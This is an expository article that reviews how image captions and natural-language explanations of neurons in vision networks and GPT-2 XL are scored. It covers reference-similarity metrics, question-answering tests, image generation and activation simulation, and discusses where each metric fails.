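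Human captions averaged 4.82 for precision and 4.35 for recall, while captions from the best system, VinVL-large, averaged 4.54 and 3.97. On CIDEr, however, the human captions scored 111.5 and VinVL-large scored 141.8. Human captions ranked fourth of five on CIDEr, barely ahead of the weakest system, and last on ROUGE-L and BLEU. They ranked first on CLIPScore, but only by 0.791 to 0.784.

One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant and a rainbow in its spray. The machine caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", had a CIDEr score of 205. The human caption, which mentioned the damage and the rainbow, scored 121, although the raters gave it full marks and gave the machine caption only 3 for recall. Any n-gram about the rainbow lowers a caption's cosine similarity to every reference that doesn't mention the rainbow. For a photograph of a tennis player celebrating in front of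 a crowd, all four systems wrote that a man was holding a racket on a court. The unusual content of a picture is often the most important, and scoring captions by their similarity to typical ones gives little credit for it. This is good evidence for the charge that reference matching rewards convention, since the higher-scoring captions were both more ordinary and less informative.

These results don't support the claim that automatic scores reward fluency. Every automatic score correlated below 0.1 with the fluency ratings. But the average fluency penalty was only 0.01 points, so there was almost no difference in fluency for the scores to reflect.

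SPICE ranked human captions first in the 2015 contest but fourth here. The two tests used different numbers of references, which may explain part of the change. Kasai and colleagues see a more general problem in researchers using the same metrics while systems improve. The same problem arose when *QuestEval* was used to score GPT-3's summaries.

### Picking out the picture and answering questions

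A caption can also be judged by an image-selection test, in which a reader uses it to find the right picture among many. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) uses CLIP as the reader and counts how often the image closest to the caption is the one it was written for. The difficulty depends on the other pictures, since "a dog" is enough if only one of them shows a dog. A caption can also pass the test because of one distinctive detail while being wrong about the rest.

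*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests captions with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, including everyday photographs, documents, product pages and scenes for robots. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5 72B, answers them from the caption alone. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0. Except on yes-or-no questions, the model can also choose "cannot answer", which earns 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of real options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that blind guessing earns on average. A caption therefore loses fewer points for leaving something out than for misleading the model. The questions come from the image, so the test detects omissions, which QAGS could not do for summaries.

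To screen out guessable questions, Yang and colleagues also had Qwen answer each candidate question ten times with neither image nor caption, and discarded those it got right more often than a threshold slightly above chance. This builds a baseline without explanations into the choice of test questions. Because the filter used the same model that later reads the captions, a different reader might still guess some answers. With an empty caption, Qwen chose "cannot answer" about 93% of the time.

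Even the strongest commercial models' captions lost information. Accuracy fell by 9 to 16% when the questions had to be answered from their captions instead of the images, and by 11 to 32% with captions from open models. Models that were almost equal at answering questions about images differed by up to 32% on this test. To score well, a model therefore has to both see the picture correctly and write down what a reader will need.

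### Detailed captions

Current models write paragraph-long captions, on which several older scores are unreliable. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 human choices between pairs of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. They checked how often each automatic score matched the human choice (first caption, second caption or tie) and whether it ranked the models in the same order as people did.

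| Score | Uses a reference? | Same choice as the human rater | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | No | 33% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | Yes | 38% | −0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | Yes | 47% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | Yes | 58% | 0.79 |
| Caption length | No | 59% | 0.71 |
| VDC-Score | Yes | 56% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o as judge | No | 63% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | Yes | 63% | 0.94 |

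CLIPScore and CIDEr tended to rank the better models lower, and a CLIP variant adapted for long text also had a negative correlation (−0.23). CLIPScore's failure shows that comparing a caption with the picture doesn't help if the model making the comparison can't follow fine detail. METEOR's results were respectable, but only slightly better than those of a rule that picks the longer caption.

The best judges were models that are given the picture and choose between two captions. One of these judges, GPT-4o, was also among the systems being ranked, which might have biased it, but three other judge models had correlations of 0.90 to 0.92. GPT-4o agreed with the human rater on 56% of the most evenly matched pairs, and human raters agreed with each other on 62%.

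Other recent work also gives little weight to word overlap. *GroundCap* (2025) found that BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L each had a correlation with human ratings of at most 0.2 in absolute value. *RubiCap* (2026) relies on *CaptionQA*, a human study and comparisons by judge models, and includes the three overlap scores only for completeness.

### Where reference similarity does well

In the 2015 contest, similarity scores averaged over each system's captions correlated strongly with rated correctness (0.89 for SPICE, 0.86 for METEOR and 0.81 for CIDEr). But CIDEr's correlation with rated detail was −0.21, though with so few systems that figure could be due to chance.

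References also help to catch a wrong word. Hessel and colleagues tested captions in which someone had replaced one noun with a plausible but false one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time. CIDEr did so 83% of the time with one reference and 91% with four. The THumB ratings show a similar pattern. A version of CLIPScore that compares the caption only with references had a correlation of 0.37 with precision and 0.11 with recall, while CLIPScore itself had 0.17 and 0.28. Combining the two gave the best overall correlation (0.41).

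For detailed captions, the better reference-based methods compare content rather than phrasing. VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers, then has a language model check whether the caption agrees with them. *Painting with Words* (2025) scores captions against 400 very detailed human descriptions and reports that its ranking of models agrees closely with human preferences. Both methods need a reference detailed enough to substitute for the image.

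## Vision neurons described in words and compared with human captions

An explanation of a neuron in an image network reads much like a caption, for example "words and letters" or "grass around animals", but it has to fit many pictures. Network Dissection, the standard early method, picked each neuron's label from a fixed list by comparing the regions where the neuron was active with regions that people had outlined and named. It could not describe anything missing from the list. Researchers then used image-captioning methods to write open-ended descriptions, and at first they also scored them the way captions are scored.

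### How MILAN captions a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called MILAN. It starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and highlights the part of each image where the neuron is most active. For training data, the team collected about 20,000 such sets from seven networks. For each set, three crowd workers each wrote one sentence about what the highlighted regions had in common. A captioning model then learned to produce a description d from a set of regions E.

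The simplest rule would be to choose the description that a person would most probably write, the one with the highest p(d | E). But the crowd workers' descriptions were often accurate and too general. One neuron responded specifically to text on screens, for instance, and the human descriptions of it were more generic. MILAN therefore looks for high pointwise mutual information:

PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

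The term p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any neuron, as estimated by a second model trained only on the written descriptions. A stock phrase is fairly likely whatever the neuron does, so the second term lowers its score relative to rarer phrases. In an invented example, "text" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "text on screens" has 0.06 for these regions and only 0.001 in general. "Text" ranks higher by p(d | E) alone, but "text on screens" ranks higher by PMI, with log 60 (about 4.1) compared with log 2 (about 0.7).

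At full weight, the second term also penalized common words such as "the", which made the descriptions ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.2 and used it only to re-rank 50 candidates to which the captioning model already gave high probability. In the invented example, "text on screens" still scores higher, at −1.43 against −1.70.

### BERTScore and the annotators' agreement

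To score MILAN, the team compared its descriptions with the crowd workers' using BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, had designed for translations and captions. A language model first turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between each token of one text and each token of the other. Every token then keeps only its best match:

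recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best match in the explanation

precision = average, over the explanation's tokens, of the best match in the reference

The final score is usually the F1 of precision and recall. As an example with invented similarities, suppose the reference is "text on screens" and the explanation is "white letters". If the best matches for the three reference words are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, recall is 0.53. If the best matches for "white" and "letters" are 0.4 and 0.8, precision is 0.60, and F1 is 0.56. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so users often rescale them so that pairs of unrelated sentences average 0, which doesn't change any ranking.

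BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases, unlike metrics based on word overlap. When the reference was "people like foreign cars", two older metrics gave "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". But across 12 systems from the 2015 captioning contest, BERTScore's F1 version had a correlation of only 0.32 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human one. The correlation was 0.89 for recall alone and −0.11 for precision. Hernandez and colleagues reported F1, and MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the annotators' descriptions. A short, safe phrase can score well on precision because each of its few words is easy to match.

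The table shows results for four networks. The team left each one out of MILAN's training before testing on it. The last column compares the annotators with one another.

| Network and training images | Network Dissection | Captioning model without the second term | MILAN | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
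| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Agreement between people is normally treated as a ceiling, because a method isn't expected to match a person better than another person does. MILAN scores above that ceiling on all four networks, and even Network Dissection, which assigns one label from a list, is about level with it. A model trained on thousands of descriptions learns what annotators typically write, and a typical phrase can be closer to each of three people's descriptions than those descriptions are to one another, so MILAN's scores don't show that it understands neurons better than people do. The scoring method may also have favored MILAN. BERTScore usually keeps the best match when there are several references. If the evaluation did this, MILAN had three chances to match, while an annotator compared with one colleague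 had one.

The low ceiling also means that three people can describe the same 15 images so differently that none of their sentences is a dependable right answer, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence about the neuron. The annotators are also sometimes wrong. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) discusses a neuron in an early layer of ResNet152 that probably detects the color blue, but that both the human annotators and the paper's own method described as an underwater neuron. The copied-error problem applies here, because a metric that uses the annotators' description as its reference would score "underwater" above "blue".

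The table gives less support to the criticism that reference matching rewards conventional descriptions. Subtracting log p(d) steers MILAN away from stock phrases, and it brought the descriptions closer to the annotators' on every network, though by only 0.01 on one of them. However, MILAN used only about 1,000 different words in more than 50,000 descriptions, while the annotators used about 4,600 for 20,000 neurons. This narrower vocabulary evidently did not lower MILAN's scores.

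Hernandez and colleagues presented the comparison as a sanity check and put more weight on whether the descriptions were useful. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random class names, where its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons chosen by the same rule from all 1,024 raised it by less than one point. This is better evidence than any of the BERTScores that the descriptions of those neurons were right, because it doesn't depend on what an annotator wrote.

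### Class names as references

The correct description is known for neurons in the last layer of a classifier, which has one neuron per class. Training makes the "sea lion" neuron, for example, respond to sea lions. Oikarinen and Weng used the class names as references for CLIP-Dissect, their labeling method. It uses CLIP, the image-text model behind CLIPScore, to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits the images that activate a neuron, and picks the best word.

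The paper scored each label by the cosine similarity between an embedding of the whole label and an embedding of the whole class name, whereas BERTScore matches token by token. It computed this score for labels of the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50, using two embedding models, CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder called mpnet.

| Method | Similarity by CLIP | Similarity by mpnet |
|---|---|---|
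| Network Dissection | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect, choosing among the class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

CLIP-Dissect is ahead by either measure, but the order of MILAN and Network Dissection depends on the encoder. A score of 0.7 means little by itself, since CLIP's text encoder gives even poor labels high values. The last two rows use the same method and images but different lists of candidate words. When the list included the class names, the method picked exactly the right one for 95% of neurons. Much of the gap between 0.53 and 0.97 therefore comes from the words available to the method.

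Hidden neurons, which make up the rest of the network, can't be tested this way because training assigns them no class. The purpose of explaining them is to find out what they do. A method that labels output neurons well may do worse on hidden ones, which may have no single correct description. For these neurons, Oikarinen and Weng had crowd workers rate on a five-point scale how well a label fitted the ten most activating images. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 and random words averaged 2.61, so raters gave some credit even to labels chosen at random.

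They also warn about such ratings. The labels usually fitted images sampled from the top 0.1% of activating images, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, only loosely related to the label.

### Predicting activations with an image-text model

Two years later, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the top images matter. They switched off each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 most activating images, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 5,000 for 31%. A description could therefore fit the top 15 images perfectly and still miss nearly all of the neuron's effect.

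They therefore scored explanations by simulation, an idea from work on language models. The simulator was SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but better suited to judging several concepts in one image separately. For each of 10,000 test images, SigLIP estimates the probability that the explanation's concept is present, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real activations. The images are a random sample of the whole collection, so a label gets no special credit for fitting the few images that activate the neuron most.

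On a ResNet-50, MILAN's descriptions averaged 0.09, Network Dissection's 0.12 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.19. On a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, MILAN scored 0.16 and Network Dissection 0.20. MILAN had scored higher than Network Dissection on BERTScore for every network. The reversal would make sense if MILAN had learned to write like the annotators without learning to predict the neurons' behavior, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two comparisons used different networks and layers. SigLIP also scores whole images, while MILAN describes highlighted regions, which may have lowered MILAN's scores.

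Oikarinen and Weng's own explanations did much better, scoring 0.38 on the ResNet-50. Each is a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to the neuron's whole range of activations. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, but the older methods described only the snow.

The winning explanations kept their advantage when the researchers replaced the SigLIP simulator with one from a different family. Another SigLIP model had helped write those explanations, so the first simulator might have made the same mistakes and scored the explanations too highly, but the result with the second simulator makes this less likely. The scores are still low. When the team replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, the best explanations scored 0.07 and MILAN scored 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the network's loss is unaffected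 and 0 is no better than always predicting the neuron's average.

### Generating pictures from the explanation

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, tested explanations from the other direction. They objected that comparing a description with annotators' sentences mostly measures agreement about the most activating images. Their method has three steps. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the explanation, the network processes them together with a control set of ordinary photographs, and a score compares the neuron's activations on the two sets. They used two scores:

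AUC = share of all pairs (one generated picture, one control) in which the generated picture activates the neuron more

MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team again checked the method on output neurons. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in four networks, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. Using class names to test the score is sounder than using a reference to rank explanations of neurons whose function nobody knows.

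On hidden neurons in six networks, MILAN's average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. CLIP-Dissect's was between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks labels from the dataset's own classes, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it selects those labels by AUC, so this score may favor it. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, which can't make very useful images from descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable to people. A human reader couldn't predict much from "similar patterns" either. But "white areas" could accurately describe a neuron in an early layer, and a low score would then reflect the limits of the generator.

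### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Telling a correct label from a random one is an easy test. In practice, wrong labels are more often nearly correct, such as "animal" or "dog" for a neuron that responds to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, where the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
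|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is the share of activating images that the label fits, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. If a neuron activates on all images of pets and no others, recall can't separate the label "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

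Asking people whether a label fits the most activating images measures only recall. The label "animal" can fit all of these images even if the neuron doesn't respond to bears, because the test leaves out images that don't activate the neuron. The same procedure can also favor labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all birds but most strongly to one species, the top images may all show that species, and its name will fit them as well as "bird" does. The test omits the images with weaker activations, which would show that the species name is incomplete.

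The team turned these two errors into sanity checks. Both start with a list of whether the right concept is present in each image. The missing-labels test randomly erases half of the positive entries, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test, which produced the earlier figures on excess breadth, doubles the number of positive entries. A sound metric's score should fall in both tests. The table shows the percentage of real neurons and other units for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged over eight settings in vision and language.

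| Metric | Half the labels erased | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, as *CoSy* uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Oikarinen and colleagues required metrics to score above 90% on both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ideal ones. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, IoU, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the cosine between activations and concept labels (a different use of cosine from comparing embedded texts). Most failures come from rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, erasing half of the labels changes accuracy by only 0.0005, because the labels of the other 999 images stay the same. The tests erased and added labels at random, whereas real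 mistakes tend to involve related concepts, but replacing the random additions with real broader categories gave nearly identical results.

Scores based on generated pictures fail the missing-labels test because of their design. They count every control photograph as lacking the concept, although some contain it, so the labels are incomplete. The evaluator therefore has to choose a metric that missing labels don't affect, and such a metric can't penalize a description for being too narrow. Pictures generated from "dog", for example, would activate the pet neuron about as reliably as pictures generated from "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only for precision and measuring recall on existing images, or having another model label every image, including the controls.

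They also tested the metrics on neurons with known functions by scoring every neuron-concept pair and checking whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored best at 0.88, IoU and F1 reached 0.81, and recall reached 0.67. Correlation fell to 0.66 with the half-top, half-random sampling described earlier.

### Scoring practice in 2026

Recent work on vision neurons has largely moved to scores based on behavior, and researchers have begun to check the simulators against people. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026, tested five labeling methods that had done well under SigLIP simulation. Crowd workers marked whether each label's concept was present in 90 images per neuron, for 100 neurons in each of two networks. This gave 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for a total of $720. The workers only judged whether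 concepts were present, whereas MILAN's annotators described the neurons themselves. The neuron's own activations then determined the score.

Correlations were lower than with SigLIP, perhaps because of careless or inconsistent answers, but the five methods ranked in the same order. This is good evidence for using SigLIP to rank methods, though it doesn't show that SigLIP's judgments are accurate for any particular neuron. The weighted-sum explanations did best, which *Beyond Top Activations* attributes to their being the only ones fitted to the full range of activations. The paper also found that methods focused on the top images tended to produce overly specific labels.

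*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to guide the search for a neuron's label. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on them. Given the scores so far, the language model proposes another concept. This continues for ten rounds, and a last step tries a broader summary of the three best concepts. The method builds on Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which also generates pictures to choose among candidate labels, but only once.

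Zaigrajew and colleagues report CoSy's AUC and MAD alongside the correlation between a neuron's activations and SigLIP's score for how well each image matches the label. LINE had the highest AUC of four methods on all six networks, averaging 0.95. It also had the highest correlation on four of them, but on the two trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect's correlation was about 25% and 60% higher, although its AUC was clearly lower (0.85 against 0.93, and 0.84 against 0.94). LINE chooses its labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron, which is close to what AUC and MAD measure, so the correlation is the most independent of the three tests.

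## GPT-2 neuron explanations scored by predicting activations

The simulation scores for vision neurons adapt a procedure that OpenAI published in May 2023 for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Text allows a finer test than images because a neuron in a language model has an activation on every token. The simulator has to predict where in a passage the neuron fires as well as whether it fires, while SigLIP gives only one estimate for a whole image.

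### From an explanation to a score

GPT-4 wrote the explanations and, in separate runs, predicted the activations. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of the neuron.

The simulator received the description and some new excerpts, with a placeholder after each token for the neuron's activation. It had to predict activations from 0 to 10, and its instructions included a few solved examples from other neurons and a note that most activations would be 0.

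A language model doesn't give a single answer at a placeholder. It assigns a probability to every token that could stand there. The procedure takes the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 and computes an expected value:

predicted activation = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k), for k from 0 to 10

Dividing by the sum corrects for any probability given to tokens other than these numbers. Suppose the simulator gives 0.50 to "0", 0.20 to "7", 0.20 to "8" and 0.10 to tokens that aren't numbers. The prediction is (1.4 + 1.6) / 0.90, or about 3.3. The most likely single answer is 0, but the expected value also reflects the 40% probability given to "7" and "8". The simulator doesn't have to generate any text, so one pass over an excerpt yields all the predictions.

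The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations, over all the tokens in the test excerpts.

### Why top excerpts are mixed with random ones

Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain only a few firings or none, and with none the correlation is undefined. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes on the method, gives another reason not to rely on random text alone, which is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does. OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which combines the neuron's most activating excerpts with random ones. The top excerpts provide firings to predict, while the random ones penalize vague descriptions, because a description that fits nearly any text leads the simulator to predict activity where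 there is none.

Scoring on random excerpts doesn't penalize every description that is too broad, because the excerpts seldom include the cases that would expose the error, such as the bare months in the invented example. EleutherAI, a research group that later proposed alternative scores, gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" in every context and still achieves a high correlation.

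Mixing top-activating and random excerpts can also hide a failure to predict how activations vary within a passage. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes directions in a model's activations that stayed high across a whole fragment of text. GPT-4's explanations could separate those fragments from random ones but could not account for the variation within them. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 8 on half the tokens of its top excerpts, 4 on the other half, and 0 throughout an equal amount of random text. A simulator that predicts the same positive number for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for the random text gets a correlation of 0.90.

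### How the explanations scored

OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The 1,000 best, with scores from 0.83 to 0.98, were mostly in the first few layers. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147.

A low score can result from a poor explanation, a poor simulator or a neuron that is hard to explain. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that the neurons account for a good part of the low scores. It searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, that would score well. GPT-4 explained a random direction and simulated its activations, an optimizer adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and the cycle repeated. According to Atkinson and Feucht,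 directions found this way in layer 10 averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The result shows that GPT-4 could explain and simulate some directions well. It doesn't show that these directions are important in the model, because the procedure searched for high scores.

OpenAI judged GPT-4's explanations to be worse than those written by human contractors. By October 2024, automatic descriptions scored higher than human ones, at least on this kind of metric. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) covered all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with human-written descriptions for a subset. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The comparison somewhat favored the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of 25 candidates, chosen by the same simulator that later compared it with the human one. The simulator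 was also trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have made it better at predicting activations from them. For one neuron, both descriptions gave reinforcement learning terms as its trigger and listed examples, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their scores, 0.83 for the automatic one and 0.74 for the human one, to a better understanding of the neuron.

OpenAI checked the score in two ways. The first was to compare it with human preferences, because explanations might contain information useful to GPT-4 but meaningless to people. Human raters tended to prefer the explanations that scored higher.

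The second check was ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard of the paper. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's normal output and its output with the simulated activations. D(average) is the same quantity when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. As in the similar test on vision neurons, a score of 1 means the simulation replaces the neuron perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the average. If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the output by 0.010 and the simulation shifts it by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Because ablation scoring takes a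 lot of compute and OpenAI found correlation a reasonable substitute, most of its results use correlation. Agreement between the two scores does not show that the explanations are correct, however. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* retested these explanations and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### The same neurons judged in three ways

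Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, compared a prediction score, a similarity score and human ratings on explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They tested whether the explainer would do better with excerpts that were easier to read. OpenAI's original prompt put an activation after every token. The "summary" prompt gave the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, and the "highlight" prompt put square brackets around those tokens. A fourth prompt combined the list and the brackets, and a fifth added activation values.

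The team simulated activations with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct because GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities. They measured similarity as the cosine between the embeddings of each new explanation and OpenAI's published description of the same neuron. Five of the paper's authors provided the human ratings, each judging one neuron per layer without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 as the explainer.

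| Prompt | Length in tokens | Simulation score | Similarity to OpenAI's description | Human rating (1 to 5) | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.847 | 3.49 | 14.2% |
| Summary | 959 | 0.212 | 0.880 | 4.31 | 32.5% |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.189 | 0.873 | 4.05 | 17.9% |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.880 | 4.20 | 20.4% |
| Highlight, summary and values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.872 | 3.84 | 15.0% |

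Simulation scores, similarity scores and human raters all ranked the original prompt last. Each score agreed with the raters on nine of the ten pairs of prompts. Simulation differed from them by ranking the prompt with values above plain highlighting, and similarity differed by ranking the combined prompt above the summary prompt, but only by 0.0001. These reversals are too small to show that either score is better.

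When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the choice of prompt made little difference. Simulation scores ranged from 0.168 to 0.175 and ratings from 4.27 to 4.40, with no statistically significant differences. The original prompt scored nominally highest on simulation, but half of those neurons had been selected for their high scores under that prompt.

Comparing embeddings was far cheaper than simulation. Lee and colleagues put the cost at $0.02 per 1,000 neurons, compared with $80 for simulation. The result also looks good for similarity, but it depends on reference descriptions that GPT-4 wrote and nobody had shown to be right. The team acknowledged that these were not ground truth, so they concentrated on neurons whose published descriptions had high simulation scores. They chose three of the four groups of neurons in the similarity test that way. The similarity score was therefore credible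 only because of the prediction score, since without simulation there would have been no grounds for trusting the reference descriptions.

The fourth group consisted of random neurons, most of which presumably had poor reference descriptions. Similarity still ranked the prompts in nearly the same order for these neurons, with averages of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the 1,000 best-explained neurons. When the reference is bad, a similarity of 0.85 may only mean that GPT-3.5 made the same guess as GPT-4, and a correct explanation could get the same score. The human ratings were not fully independent of the reference either, because raters examined each neuron on OpenAI's website, which also displayed OpenAI's description. They were instructed to study the activations too.

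Lee and colleagues had one set of references that were certainly correct, the 19 "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI made by inventing activation patterns to fit a chosen description. The summary prompt beat the original by only 0.008 in similarity to these references, about a quarter of its lead in similarity to GPT-4's descriptions. Similarity to GPT-4 may therefore have exaggerated the improvement, but the puzzles are few and artificial, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

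### What the simulator takes away and what it adds

A weak simulator may underrate a good explanation. This risk applied to OpenAI's own simulator, since larger models simulated better but none had reached human level. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. One group of neurons had published explanations that scored above 0.35 with GPT-4 as the simulator. When GPT-4 explained such neurons again with the original prompt, and the weaker simulator was used for scoring, the average score was 0.228. Some of the drop must come from selecting neurons for high scores, and some from the extra refinement that OpenAI gave its published explanations.

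With the summary prompt, on neurons from this group, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.293 in simulation and GPT-4's scored 0.225. Human raters scored GPT-4's explanations higher, at 4.40 against 4.31 for GPT-3.5's. The two explainers were tested on different samples of neurons, but the gap in simulation scores is about ten times its standard error. A GPT-3.5 simulator may work better with GPT-3.5's phrasing. Whatever the reason, a simulation score depends on both the explanation and the simulator, so scores from different simulators should not be compared.

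The usual reply is to build a better simulator. Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly from a description and an excerpt, using the real activations of about 2,000 neurons as targets. This made simulation faster and reduced the compute it needed enough to rank dozens of candidate descriptions per neuron. But it strengthens the opposite objection, that a high score may be due to the simulator rather than the description. A simulator trained on many real neurons can learn what neurons in general tend to fire on. The descriptions in the first round of training were also unranked guesses, many of them presumably wrong, and rewarding a model for correct predictions from a wrong description teaches it to rely on the excerpt instead. The team trained a second simulator on the best-scoring descriptions to reduce this problem.

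In one of their examples, five explanations of the same neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. A simulator that used only the excerpts would have given all five the same score, so the simulators' predictions did depend on the explanation. The highest-scoring explanation was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "CAB", while the lowest-scoring was a well-formed phrase about technical information and official documentation. In this case at least, the prediction score did not reward fluency. A simulator could still add a similar amount to every explanation's score, and detecting that requires a baseline without the explanation.

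The third objection is that correlation ignores scale and any constant offset. If a neuron is always either off or fully on, a simulator that predicts 5 when it is off and 10 when it is on has a correlation of 1 with it. This is reasonable for ranking explanations, because a phrase such as "words about retail" doesn't specify units of activation and should not lose points for that. It is less reasonable for judging whether the simulated neuron could replace the real one. Ablation scoring is stricter here, since a replacement of the wrong size can change what the model does next. Feldhus and Kopf note that rounding activations to the 0 to 10 scale also discards detail.

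Even a perfect correlation between predicted and actual activations would not show what function the neuron serves. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the explanation "fires on periods" predicts its activations equally well in both cases.

### Simulation as a target in 2026

OpenAI's method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, offers a version modified for newer models on its *oai_token-act-pair* page. Researchers have also begun to write explanations explicitly to raise the score.

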